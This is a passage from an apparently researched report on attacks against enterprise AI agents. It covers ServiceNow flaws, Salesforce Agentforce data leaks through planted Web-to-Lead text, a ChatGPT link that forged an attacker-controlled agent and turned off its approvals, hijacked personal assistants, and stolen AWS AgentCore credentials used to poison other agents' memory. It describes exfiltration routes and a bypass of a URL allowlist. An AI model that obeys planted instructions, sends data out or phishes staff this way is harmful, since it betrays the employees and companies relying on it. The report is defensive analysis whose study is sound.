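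The fourth row supports Snyk's position. If ServiceNow had required a real login, an outsider could not have given the Record Management agent orders, however powerful it was. Repairing the identity check was therefore the more complete fix against impersonation. Removing the agent would have stopped the attack Costello demonstrated, but outsiders could still have posed as employees and looked for another agent.

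The AI's share of the damage is harder to determine. A conventional program that created any record on request would have been just as dangerous behind the same identity check. The language model added the ability to turn an English sentence into two dependent steps and pass an identifier that Costello could not see from the first to the second. A script could have done the same, but a developer would have had to write it for that purpose and leave it where the chatbot could run it, whereas the agent was general enough that nobody at the company had to build anything.

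Snyk's account also omits that ServiceNow created the weak connections so AI agents could communicate, and included them with its AI agents application. In the catalogue, ServiceNow classes the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's excessive power at least as well as the missing login.

"Most severe" remains AppOmni's opinion, but "AI-driven" fairly describes how the attack reached its full effect. The underlying failure was in authentication, and the model behaved as it should have if the administrator had really been speaking. This matters when an operator decides what to fix, because better model training would not have stopped BodySnatcher. A proper login, in turn, would not stop the planted ticket, since its author was already a legitimate user.

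Costello took over an agent that ServiceNow had supplied, so The Stack's claim that the flaw let outsiders create rogue agents goes further than the evidence. A later section on OpenAI's Workspace Agents describes an attack that created a new agent for the intruder.

### The flaws disclosed in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 ServiceNow disclosed four more flaws. Three are in the ServiceNow AI Platform and have the maximum score of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*.

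| Entry | What an intruder could do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18885 | Run code on the platform, and read or change data | 10 |
| CVE-2026-18886 | Create or change data, and so gain higher rights | 10 |
| CVE-2026-74820 | Run commands on the underlying database | 10 |
| CVE-2026-6876 | Break out of the restricted area for scripts and run code | 8.7 |

In MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026), ServiceNow describes the first flaw as code injection. It attributes the second to faulty access control in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation via System Configuration Image Upload Processor* (2026), though some press reports count this one as code injection too. The third is SQL injection, the old attack on databases that David C contrasted with prompt injection, according to the description reproduced in *CVE-2026-74820* (2026) by INCIBE,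 Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

None of these three flaws requires a login, but the fourth might. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, notes that ServiceNow's description of the fourth flaw mentions an intruder without a login, while its severity rating assumes an intruder with low privileges.

Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* describes the AI Platform as the layer on which ServiceNow builds its agent features. The August flaws are connected to agents only by their location in that layer. ServiceNow does not mention agents, models or prompts in its descriptions of the three critical flaws. The catalogue entries for the first two list general releases of the platform, such as Yokohama and Zurich, whereas the entry for BodySnatcher names the AI agents application. Calling the August flaws agent vulnerabilities would therefore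 mean relying on the product's name.

ServiceNow stores agent team membership in tables, so an intruder who could change any data might put a powerful agent on the same team as one that reads tickets from strangers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, and an intruder with that much control would rarely need an agent's help inside ServiceNow. An agent might be more useful for reaching other applications through its connectors. Writing about BodySnatcher, Snyk similarly argues that control of ServiceNow can give an intruder a way into Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and other connected systems.

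ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, gave self-hosted customers the patches, and said it knew of no malicious exploitation of the three critical flaws. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) lists no exploitation of the first flaw, but cautions that a lack of evidence does not mean customers are safe.

Two other ServiceNow flaws from the same summer may have done more harm, again with no reported role for agents. In July the threat intelligence firm Defused reported attacks using CVE-2026-6875, which lets an outsider run code on the platform. ServiceNow replied that it had seen no evidence linking the activity to systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026). The attackers may still have reached companies that run the software themselves. According to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth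 RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026), ServiceNow protected its hosted systems the day after researchers reported the flaw in April, but self-hosted customers received their updates only in July.

The other case was a confirmed intrusion. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches vulnerability after unauthorized access* reports that outsiders retrieved data from some customers' systems through an interface that did not require a login, until ServiceNow restricted the interface on 5 June. ServiceNow has not disclosed what they took, but it advised customers to replace any passwords and access tokens that might have been in the exposed data.

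## Salesforce: hidden instructions sent through a public enquiry form

A stranger can add text to a company's Salesforce database without the account that the planted ServiceNow ticket required or the broken identity check that BodySnatcher depended on. Salesforce provides a form, called Web-to-Lead, that companies put on their public websites. When a visitor enters a name, an email address and a question, Salesforce stores the enquiry as a lead, the record of a potential customer.

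Two companies that sell security products for AI agents found that a visitor could use this form to extract data through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building such agents. In July 2025, Noma Security reported an attack it named ForcedLeak. Zenity, which had earlier got Salesforce's Einstein assistant to replace customers' email addresses, published a similar attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. SalesBleed got past a control that Salesforce had begun to enforce because of ForcedLeak.

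### From an enquiry to a leak

Noma hid its instructions in the form's description field, where a visitor normally explains what they want. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the field's limit as about 42,000 characters, far more than most enquiries need. Salesforce stored the text with the rest of the lead, and the instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about that lead.

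According to Information Security Buzz, the agent then followed both the employee's request and the stranger's instructions. It gathered customer data, which left the company in a request for an image. When an agent's answer includes an image from elsewhere on the web, the employee's browser fetches it without the employee clicking anything, and the image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server.

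SalesBleed took the same path. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, written for a Russian security news site, reports that when an employee asked Agentforce to process a new lead, the agent treated the planted text as part of the task. The agent in Zenity's test environment could query accounts (records of the companies a business deals with) as well as leads, according to a Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. Zenity had the agent collect company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity as saying that the planted text "could have asked for anything" within reach of the agent's query tool.

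Poireault writes that the attack worked "without any interaction from the victim". Nobody had to click a link or give away a password, but in Antipov's account an employee still had to ask the agent about the lead. This is a small obstacle, because sales staff are supposed to look at new leads.

The planted lead also stays in the database after a failed attempt, and Antipov points out that each new request about it gives the instructions another chance to work. If they had a 1 per cent chance of working on each request, and the requests were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred requests would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since instructions that fail once with a model will probably fail with it again, but an intruder can submit many leads with different wording.

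### Why the intruder needed no extra rights

Many intrusions, including BodySnatcher, depend on privilege escalation, in which someone gains rights that the system's owner did not mean to give them. In the Salesforce attacks, nobody's rights changed, and every step would have passed an access check. The visitor submitted a form that the company had published, the employee asked about leads as part of her job, the agent queried accounts it had access to, and the employee's browser loaded an image, as browsers routinely do.

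The reports differ on whose permissions the agent used, though it was a confused deputy either way. Antipov writes that it could read the records open to the employee, while 三村 refers to the agent's own legitimate permissions. Operators need to know which is true of their own agents, because limiting the damage would mean narrowing the employee's access in the first case and the agent's in the second.

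Zenity attributes the risk to three features in combination: the agent reads records that outsiders submit, can query sensitive data, and displays links or images in its answers. According to the Zenity report that Poireault quotes, any agent like this "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place". Willison, the developer whose rule of thumb about privileges David C cites, calls much the same combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He argues that the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack is to remove one of the three.

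Removing the untrusted text would mean giving up the form or keeping agents away from leads, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a sales agent. Limiting the private data the agent can read is more practical. If the agent that handles new leads could read nothing else, planted text could expose only other people's enquiries. That would still leak names and contact details, but less than exposing every account. However, salespeople often want to know whether the company already does business with the firm that sent an enquiry, and the agent can't answer that without access to the accounts. Salesforce chose to work on the third element, the route by which data can leave.

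### The list of permitted destinations

When Noma found ForcedLeak, Salesforce already had a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load images and other material from. The policy should have prevented an agent's answer from loading an image from a server Noma chose. But one of the listed domains had expired, and the policy still allowed it, so anyone who registered the domain could receive whatever browsers sent there.

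*ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attack also exploited an overly permissive model and poor validation of the context the agent was given. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Noma had also tested whether the agent would answer requests unrelated to its job.

Salesforce's repair addressed how data left the system. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 the company had secured the expired domain again and begun to enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein. This feature checks the links and images in an agent's output and blocks any that lead to an address outside an approved list. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted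 URLs".

Zenity showed that some output could still reach such addresses. To enforce the list, Salesforce's software had to find the web addresses in the agent's answer and compare each one with the list. The employee's browser then processed the same answer and identified addresses by its own rules. Antipov reports that Salesforce's check mishandled certain addresses. If the check missed an address that the browser recognised, the browser could send a request that the list should have blocked. Even with a completely accurate list, the repair depended on both programs identifying addresses in the same way.

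This problem can arise wherever one program inspects text and another acts on it. Salesforce could fix the check each time someone finds an address it misreads, but blocking all outside images in an agent's answers would be more robust. A sales agent's users would probably not miss the images much.

Zenity's second version of the leak did not need images. It used Slack, which Salesforce owns and which automatically fetches information from links in messages to display previews. The agent's message contained a link with company data in its address, and Slack contacted the intruder's server as soon as the link appeared. A rule in the employee's browser would not have prevented this, because Slack made the request.

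Antipov writes that Agentforce could also tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already left. An employee who saw that notice would have had little reason to report a theft. Poireault describes the leak as using DNS, which computers consult to find the server behind a web address. A computer does this lookup before it loads anything from the server, so a control that acts only when the content arrives is too late to stop the leak.

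Salesforce requires human approval when its Coworker assistant changes a record, but that kind of approval would not have covered the image either. The agent only read records and wrote an answer. The leak happened when the browser displayed that answer, which neither the employee nor the platform would normally regard as an action by the agent.

### Phishing by the company's own agent

Zenity also used the form to target the company's employees through the agent. Agentforce's standard Slack actions include one that replies to a thread. Antipov reports that the agent could use it without anyone's confirmation, and that the resulting message did not clearly show who had triggered it. A stranger with no access to the company's Slack could therefore plant a lead that made the agent post a phishing message there, to trick employees into opening a harmful link or giving away a password.

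Employees who have learned to be suspicious of emails from strangers have less reason to suspect a reply from their own company's agent in a thread they are already following. They would assume that a colleague had asked for it. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the agent's name was genuine, and the reply didn't name a colleague, so there was nobody obvious to ask.

Intruders already deceive people through workplace chat without using an agent. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes campaigns that phished employees through external chat channels and impersonated trusted senders through genuine platform notifications and direct messages. Zenity's attack could have let such intruders send messages from inside the company without stealing anyone's account. In 2024, before Zenity's attack, the security firm PromptArmor found that prompt injection could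 expose data from private channels through Slack's AI assistant and might also enable phishing, according to OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024). Slack patched that flaw.

Salesforce now identifies the person on whose behalf the agent posts a message, and by default requires the user's confirmation for risky Slack actions. Naming the user lets recipients check with that colleague and gives investigators a starting point, but it could also make a phishing message more convincing, because the colleague is real and did use the agent that day. Confirmation matters more because it can stop the message from being sent. Unlike in BodySnatcher, the approval request goes to a real employee. She only asked about a sales lead, so if she reads the proposed message to her colleagues, she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

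### Disclosure and repair

| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025, by Noma | 1 June 2026, by Zenity |
| Way in | Web-to-Lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| Ways out | An image from an expired domain that was still on the permitted list | An image or a Slack preview, using an address that the check misread |
| Harm without a way out | None reported | Phishing messages in Slack |
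| Repairs | Domain secured and Trusted URLs enforced by 8 September 2025 | Address check repaired in August 2026; sender's name and confirmation added in Slack by 21 September |
| Made public | 25 September 2025 | 24 September 2026 |

Salesforce took six weeks to repair ForcedLeak and sixteen to complete the repairs for SalesBleed, which involved more parts. Poireault dates the repair of the address check to 18 August and writes that it resolved the issues. According to Zenity's research, as reported by 三村, the repair of the address check was confirmed on 19 August, the repair of the Slack attribution on 20 August, and the repair of the confirmation step only on 21 September. The August repair therefore dealt with the data leak, but the protection against phishing was not complete, or at least not confirmed, until a month later.

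The number of companies exposed is unclear. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ForcedLeak affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, but gives no total. According to Dataconomy, Noma itself gave the flaw its severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

三村 found no entry for SalesBleed in the public catalogue of security flaws and no confirmed exploitation of it in public documents. This is only a little reassuring, because a company could easily have missed the traces a theft would have left: an ordinary-looking lead, a query that the agent had permission to make and perhaps a notice that the platform had blocked something.

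### Closing the exit while the agent can still be persuaded

None of these repairs changed how the agent reads a lead. 三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that does not prevent prompt injection itself. SalesBleed showed that text from the same public form could still redirect an agent in 2026. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that Capsule Security had found similar injection flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that spring, which let attackers extract company data through public forms, and that both vendors issued patches. The entry, part of which an AI system wrote, says the flaws "were exploited in practice", but it describes a discovery by researchers, so it is poor evidence of a real theft.

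Engineers have good reason to work on the exit first. Willison thinks the means of sending data out is generally the easiest of the three elements to remove. An exit can also be tested more conclusively than a model. A model that has ignored the instructions in a thousand planted leads may still follow those in the next one, but if the platform never loads outside images, no wording in a lead will make it load one.

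Willison recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, whereas a list of permitted addresses only limits where the data can go. The list works only if somebody keeps it current, the software recognises every address, and the rule applies in every application that might open a link. ForcedLeak exploited a list that was out of date, and SalesBleed exploited software that failed to recognise an address. The Slack preview shows why the rule has to apply in every application.

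Image-based leaks have also affected other vendors' products. Zenity traces the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against an agent in Microsoft's Bing, and treats EchoLeak as a later example. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but in December 2026 *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to extract data from Copilot by email, again without a click.

Repairs can help the next researcher or intruder. Elad Meged of Novee Security repeatedly broke into the default setup of an Anthropic coding agent and received a bounty each time. He told Help Net Security in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that each patch closed the specific hole he had reported, but "the patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". He doesn't consider the patches careless, but he objects that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor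 regard each as closed while the underlying exposure remains. Coding agents differ from sales agents, but the sequence at Salesforce was similar, as Zenity got past the control that Salesforce had enforced after Noma's report.

A more serious limit is that some attacks don't need to send data out of the company. The Slack message, Zenity's earlier attack on Einstein and Costello's planted ticket on ServiceNow all did their harm inside, so even a perfect list of web destinations would not have stopped them. The confirmation step in Slack is a more useful fix because it limits what the agent can do after an attacker has manipulated it, but it covers only the actions for which Salesforce requires it.

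Operators can also reduce the risk from text that arrives through the form. Noma advised customers to validate form entries, clean data from untrusted sources and use filters that look for injected text, according to Salesforce Ben. Validation works better for a phone number than for a description, where a genuine customer may write almost anything, but a short length limit would still leave an intruder less room for detailed instructions. Operators can also decide whether an agent that reads new leads needs access to every account. Hackread passes on advice to audit existing leads for unusual submissions. This is worth doing even after the repairs, because a lead planted before them may still be in the database, where an employee could ask the agent about it.

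## OpenAI Workspace Agents: a link that built an agent working for the attacker

The intruders in the ServiceNow and Salesforce tests could use only agents that the company already ran. On 4 June 2026 Zenity's research group, Zenity Labs, reported a flaw in ChatGPT that let an intruder create a new one. If an employee clicked the intruder's link to the genuine ChatGPT site, OpenAI's software created an agent under her account, which then followed instructions the intruder sent by email. Zenity named the flaw AgentForger and made it public on 23 July, after OpenAI had fixed it.

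### How the link built an agent

OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 for companies and schools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), they run on OpenAI's servers, so they can work on a schedule while nobody is at a computer. The agents reach company data through connectors to other rented software, such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, because ChatGPT doesn't hold a company's tickets or customer records as ServiceNow and Salesforce do.

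An employee makes an agent by describing the job to another AI system, the builder. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder drafts a plan and the employee reviews it. She can test the agent in a preview before creating it, and she decides which of its actions need approval.

With AgentForger, she made none of these decisions. A link to the builder's page could contain a first instruction for the builder. When the page opened, it submitted the instruction immediately instead of leaving it in the text box for her to read, and the builder carried it out as if she had typed it.

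In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent from a template and attached the connectors that the employee had already authorised. It then turned off approvals for Outlook and published the agent. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the builder set twelve hourly schedules five minutes apart, so that the agent ran every five minutes. The builder also started the preview, which used the employee's real accounts with the approvals already off.

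The link opened the builder in front of the employee, so the attack was not quite as silent as Zenity's description suggests. But she might have expected to see an agent being built, because Zenity's sample phishing email offered her a time-saving agent template. Closing the page once the agent was live would not stop it.

### From one forged request to a lasting agent

Zenity classifies the flaw as cross-site request forgery, an old attack on websites. A browser normally attaches proof of the user's login to the requests it sends to a site, even when she follows a link from someone else. If a bank's website made a payment whenever a logged-in customer opened a certain address, a stranger could take her money by getting her to click a link to it. The browser would be a confused deputy. Websites usually prevent this by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain or by asking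 the user to confirm, but the builder did neither.

An ordinary forged request performs one action that the intruder has to choose in advance, and the intruder usually can't see the website's reply. With AgentForger, the intruder had to forge only the request that built the agent. The agent then emailed the intruder the result of each task, so the intruder could read it before choosing the next one.

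Zenity Labs tested this by emailing the agent a series of tasks. The agent first searched the employee's mail, chats, files and calendar and returned a map of the organisation's people and projects. Later it found the terms of a merger or acquisition, a board presentation about missed revenue and planned job cuts, and a file of employees' pay. It also collected passwords from Slack messages. Like the intruder in BodySnatcher, it could pose as an employee, and it sent her colleagues a Teams message linking to a fake Microsoft login page.

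Unlike the agent in the Salesforce attacks, which obeyed a stranger's text although its instructions gave the stranger no authority, the forged agent had standing instructions to obey emails from the intruder's address. In its launch announcement, OpenAI had promised safeguards that help agents "stay aligned with your instructions" when they encounter misleading outside content. Such safeguards would have been little use here, because the agent's instructions came from the intruder.

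Zenity gives no success rates. It also used a pretext to request passwords, possibly because a plain request had failed, though Zenity doesn't say so. Its press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), mentions phishing campaigns inside the targeted company that "created additional compromised agents". That claim needs some caution because the two technical posts describe phishing for passwords but no second agent.

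### Who was exposed

Besides clicking the link, the employee had to meet three conditions:

- She was logged in to ChatGPT.
- Her account had access to workspace agents.
- She had already authorised at least one connector, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive.

The version that took instructions by email also needed a connector to her mailbox. Someone who had connected only Google Drive might still have had an agent built in her name, but the intruder would have needed another way to direct it.

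As Zenity said in its press release, any organisation using workspace agents with authorised connectors was exposed. OpenAI leaves the agents off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, and administrators who turn them on can let some employees run agents but not build them. Those employees were probably safe, although Zenity reports no test of this.

The feature was also new. According to OpenAI's release notes, it became generally available on 22 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), seventeen days before the repair, though some companies had used a preview version since April.

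### Consent given earlier and for another purpose

The employee had agreed to connect Outlook to ChatGPT, perhaps months earlier so that ChatGPT could find old messages for her. Her consent covered ChatGPT's use of the mailbox, regardless of which agent used it, for what purpose or on whose instructions. No consent screen appeared when the builder attached Outlook to the new agent, because the connection already existed.

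Asking her again for each new agent would have helped a little, but an employee who had clicked on an offer of a useful agent might well have agreed to connect it to her email. She would have been less likely to approve an email that sent her colleagues' pay details to a stranger. By default, workspace agents ask for that kind of approval before they send, edit or delete anything.

The builder turned this safeguard off because the intruder instructed it to. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), written before Zenity's report, says an agent's author has "flexibility" to configure approvals. This is reasonable, since an agent that prepares a report overnight is not much use if it stops to wait for approval. But it relies on the author being the employee whose accounts the agent will use. In this attack, OpenAI's platform did not ask anyone for approval, whereas in BodySnatcher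 the platform sent the request to the intruder.

A company's general approval settings would not have made up for this. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that those settings apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while a workspace agent follows the settings its author chose. So a company could require ChatGPT to ask before even reading an email in a conversation, and still have an agent that sends email without asking.

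The administrator had other controls, which the builder could not change. The table compares them with the controls that the employee or the agent's author sets. The last three results are inferences from OpenAI's documentation.

| Control | Who sets it | Effect on a forged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a connector | The employee | None, because she had already consented |
| Approval before an action | The agent's author | None, because the builder turned it off |
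| Limits on one agent's actions | The agent's author | None, unless the intruder asked for them |
| Permission to build agents | An administrator | Would probably have prevented the attack for employees without it |
| Apps and actions available to the whole company | An administrator | Could have kept every agent from sending email |
| Limits on the details of an action across the company | An administrator | Could have kept agents from emailing outside addresses |

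The limit on outside addresses looks the most useful of these, because it would have blocked the reports to the intruder while still letting agents write to colleagues. However, a sales agent that can't write to customers is much less useful. The limit would also need to cover every application that can send something out. Zenity's tests included a calendar invitation with an attendee the intruder controlled, which a rule about email would not have stopped.

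### The repair

OpenAI accepted Zenity's report on 5 June and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instruction. This closed the route completely, because a link could no longer give the builder instructions.

The second cause Zenity identified was that one instruction in ordinary language could both build an agent and turn off its approvals. Zenity describes only one repair, which was to remove that part of the link, and OpenAI still allows "Never ask" for some applications, according to its help page. An intruder who found another way to instruct the builder might be able to repeat the attack. OpenAI could reduce that risk by making the author turn off approvals by hand, with a switch the builder can't operate.

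The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire the builder in November 2026. But the article describes a drag-and-drop tool that appears to be a separate product with a similar name, so operators should not count on the workspace builder being retired.

Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports the same. The account of OpenAI's response also comes from Zenity. Because OpenAI runs the service, it is better placed than Zenity to search for forged agents, but it does not appear to have published the results of any search.

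Companies can look for a forged agent themselves, so SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* goes too far in calling the agent "completely invisible to the victim organization". The employee could have found it in ChatGPT's list of agents she had built. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can retrieve every agent's configuration, its change history and a record of each run. Zenity itself, in promoting a product that lists a company's agents, writes that a forged agent shows up like any other and that "its own details give it away". An instruction to obey emails from an outside address is much easier to recognise than BodySnatcher's traces, which looked like an administrator's normal work. But somebody still has to read the instruction, and companies on the cheaper Business plan don't get the same detailed records.

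Such a review is still worth doing. Removing the instruction from the link would not delete an agent the builder had already created, so a forged agent that nobody noticed in May could still be running.

### Continuing orders to agents that already exist

An intruder can also keep giving orders to an agent that somebody else built. Johann Rehberger, who extracted data from Microsoft's Bing through images in 2023, demonstrated this in March 2026. *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a server of the same name that hijacked agents regularly contact for new tasks. Malicious software has long collected commands this way, but Rehberger wrote his in ordinary language and left each agent to work out the steps. In one case, he asked an agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

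He hijacked three personal assistants, OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, through indirect prompt injection. One read a planted document, one received an email and one visited a website. OpenClaw ran a routine check every 30 minutes by default, so he had it add his instructions to that check. NanoClaw had no such check, so he had it create a scheduled task instead. The later section on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore describes how an intruder can make a hijacking last by altering an agent's memory.

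The agents Rehberger hijacked did not always obey him. One discovered the added instructions while summarising its notes for the day, another began to ignore them after a while, and others followed them only in part. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, caught more attacks, but after some testing he found reliable ways past it. He does not say how many attempts failed. Still, these failures suggest one advantage of building a new agent instead of hijacking an existing one. A hijacked assistant has instructions from its owner that may conflict with the intruder's, whereas Zenity's agent existed only to carry out the intruder's tasks.

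Operators often save money by using a cheaper model for routine checks. Rehberger advises against this because weaker models are easier to hijack, and suggests running the checks less often instead. He also recommends that companies record the prompts their agents receive, watch for changes to the agents' configuration, and have a way to immediately disable an agent and replace its credentials. After an attack like Zenity's, a company would also have to change any passwords the agent could have found in Slack or email, because the intruder might already have them.

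## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: from one hijacked agent to all the others

The forged ChatGPT agent could reach only what one employee had connected. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack that spread much further. Zenity's researchers sent one message to a public agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and obtained credentials that gave them access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

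AgentCore is a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to companies. *Inside the Agent Stack*, a guide by Salameh published by Zenity, contrasts it with SaaS platforms that hide their inner workings behind simple screens. On AgentCore, a company's own developers write the agents in code, and Amazon runs them. These agents often work with rented business software such as Salesforce, so they may hold credentials for it. A company could easily run its public chatbot and its internal agents in the same account (its own space on AWS) and the same region (a geographical area where Amazon has data centres).

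### From a chat message to a set of keys

A program on AWS gets its permissions from a role, a named set of permissions. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role, and the program collects them from a metadata service, an internal address that only software on the same machine is supposed to reach. This setup assumes that any request from inside the machine comes from a program entitled to the credentials.

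An agent that fetches web pages for strangers breaks this assumption. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support chatbot with an ordinary tool for consulting an outside knowledge base. Amazon gave the agent its own small virtual machine but did not block the agent's tools from reaching the metadata service. The researchers instructed the agent to query that service instead of the knowledge base. Because the tool ran inside the virtual machine, the service answered, and the agent gave its own credentials to the person in the chat.

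Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request that the outsider could not make directly. Traditionally this required a mistake in the code that fetched the page. In Zenity's test the tool worked normally, and the model chose the address because a stranger asked it to. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Decoder's report, says the test agent used a web tool that came with Strands, a framework for building agents. Other companies could therefore have had the same tool without writing any careless code themselves.

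*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that the only new part of the attack is that a sentence in a chat is enough to start it, and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. Once the researchers had the credentials, they could call Amazon's services directly with the permissions of the agent's role, without having to persuade the agent of anything. A better-trained model or a filter on its answers might have stopped the credentials from being stolen, but not the later steps, which didn't involve the public agent.

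### What the keys opened

The default role gave the chatbot access to AgentCore resources throughout the region, though it needed only its own. According to Spcnet.it, the researchers could list the other agents, start them and read their active sessions. They could also download the packages AWS used to run each agent, which let them read its source code.

An intruder can learn from an agent's code which systems it uses and what its developers told it to do. The conversations may be more damaging, because employees tell an internal agent things they wouldn't type into a public chatbot. The researchers also reached stored credentials, including access tokens for outside services. An intruder could use these tokens to get into the company's software outside AWS. Narrowing the role's permissions afterwards would not cancel the tokens.

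On ServiceNow, Costello's planted ticket worked only because one agent could enlist another. In AgentCorruption, an intruder could reach the other agents through the role they all shared, even if the first agent had no information about them and no way to contact them.

A shared role also makes the best-protected agent no safer than the weakest. Suppose a company has three public agents, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving away its credentials in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If the company's payroll agent shares their role, it has the same 27 per cent chance of exposure, even if no stranger can send it a message. With separate, narrow roles, the public agents would add nothing to its risk.

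### Why altered memory outlasts the repair

The credentials also let the researchers change other agents' long-term memory. A model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, so developers add a store of text outside the model. The agent's software saves facts and instructions there and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. Memory poisoning means planting text in this store to influence what the agent does later.

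In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, but that a planted memory may come back "weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". Spcnet.it reports that Zenity researchers planted instructions that made an agent keep forwarding its conversations to a destination they controlled.

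Suppose the company then discovers the intrusion. The stolen credentials expire, the administrator blocks the metadata service and narrows the role, and the intruder can no longer get in. But the planted text is still in the store. When an employee next talks to the agent, the software adds the text to the model's input, and the agent may follow it again. Unlike Rehberger, who sent new orders to his hijacked assistants, the intruder does not have to send any.

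Memory poisoning often starts with a web page or an email that an agent reads and partly saves. An intruder with AgentCorruption's credentials could instead write directly to the memory store, so the agent had no chance to reject the text before it was saved. To leak a conversation, the intruder still needed the model to follow the planted text when it appeared, and the agent needed a way to send the conversation out. Even without one, a planted memory might have made the agent give employees false information.

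Cleaning up is difficult because a planted instruction may look like the agent's other notes. Deleting the whole memory would remove the instruction, but also everything useful the agent had saved. A record of which role wrote each entry would make the search easier, since a public chatbot has no good reason to write to the payroll agent's memory. Kasabji says researchers, not attackers, have done most of the memory poisoning so far. He also notes that a planted memory needs no malicious program running in the background, so the usual search for such a program would find nothing.

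### One role for all the agents or one for each

The table compares the default role in Zenity's test with a narrower role that allows access only to the public agent's own resources. The results for the narrower role are inferences from what it would permit.

| Step | Default role | Role limited to the public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the agent to give away its credentials | Succeeded | Would still succeed |
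| List and start other agents | Succeeded | Would fail |
| Download other agents' source code | Succeeded | Would fail |
| Read other agents' conversations | Succeeded | Would fail |
| Read other agents' stored credentials | Succeeded | Would fail |
| Change other agents' memory | Succeeded | Would fail |
| Read or change the public agent's own data | Possible | Possible, as far as its job requires |

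A narrow role would have limited the damage to one agent, though that agent would have been just as easy to deceive. This is a considerable improvement, but the last row could still be serious. If a support chatbot keeps every customer's conversations in one store and its role gives access to all of it, one customer could steal the role's credentials and read what all the others wrote.

Amazon also recommends limits for individual users. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives the example of sales and finance staff using the same agent. Each employee's login information travels with the request, and the database checks it before returning any records. A salesperson who asks for invoices gets none, even if a prompt injection has led the agent to treat her request as authorized. Amazon's engineers write that "no amount of prompt manipulation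 can bypass those boundaries".

That is true only if the agent has no broader credentials of its own. In AgentCorruption, an intruder could bypass the user's limits by stealing the agent's role. AWS therefore tells developers in its documentation to restrict both the agent's role and the user's identity. The role should start with no permissions and gain only those its task requires, while limits that depend on the user should be set on the user's identity. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do even if someone later adds permissions to it.

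Matt Garman, Amazon's chief executive for cloud services, proposed a simpler limit in November 2026, writing that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). By the same reasoning, a public chatbot's role should give access to little more than what the company would show any visitor and what the agent needs to run.

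### What Amazon changed

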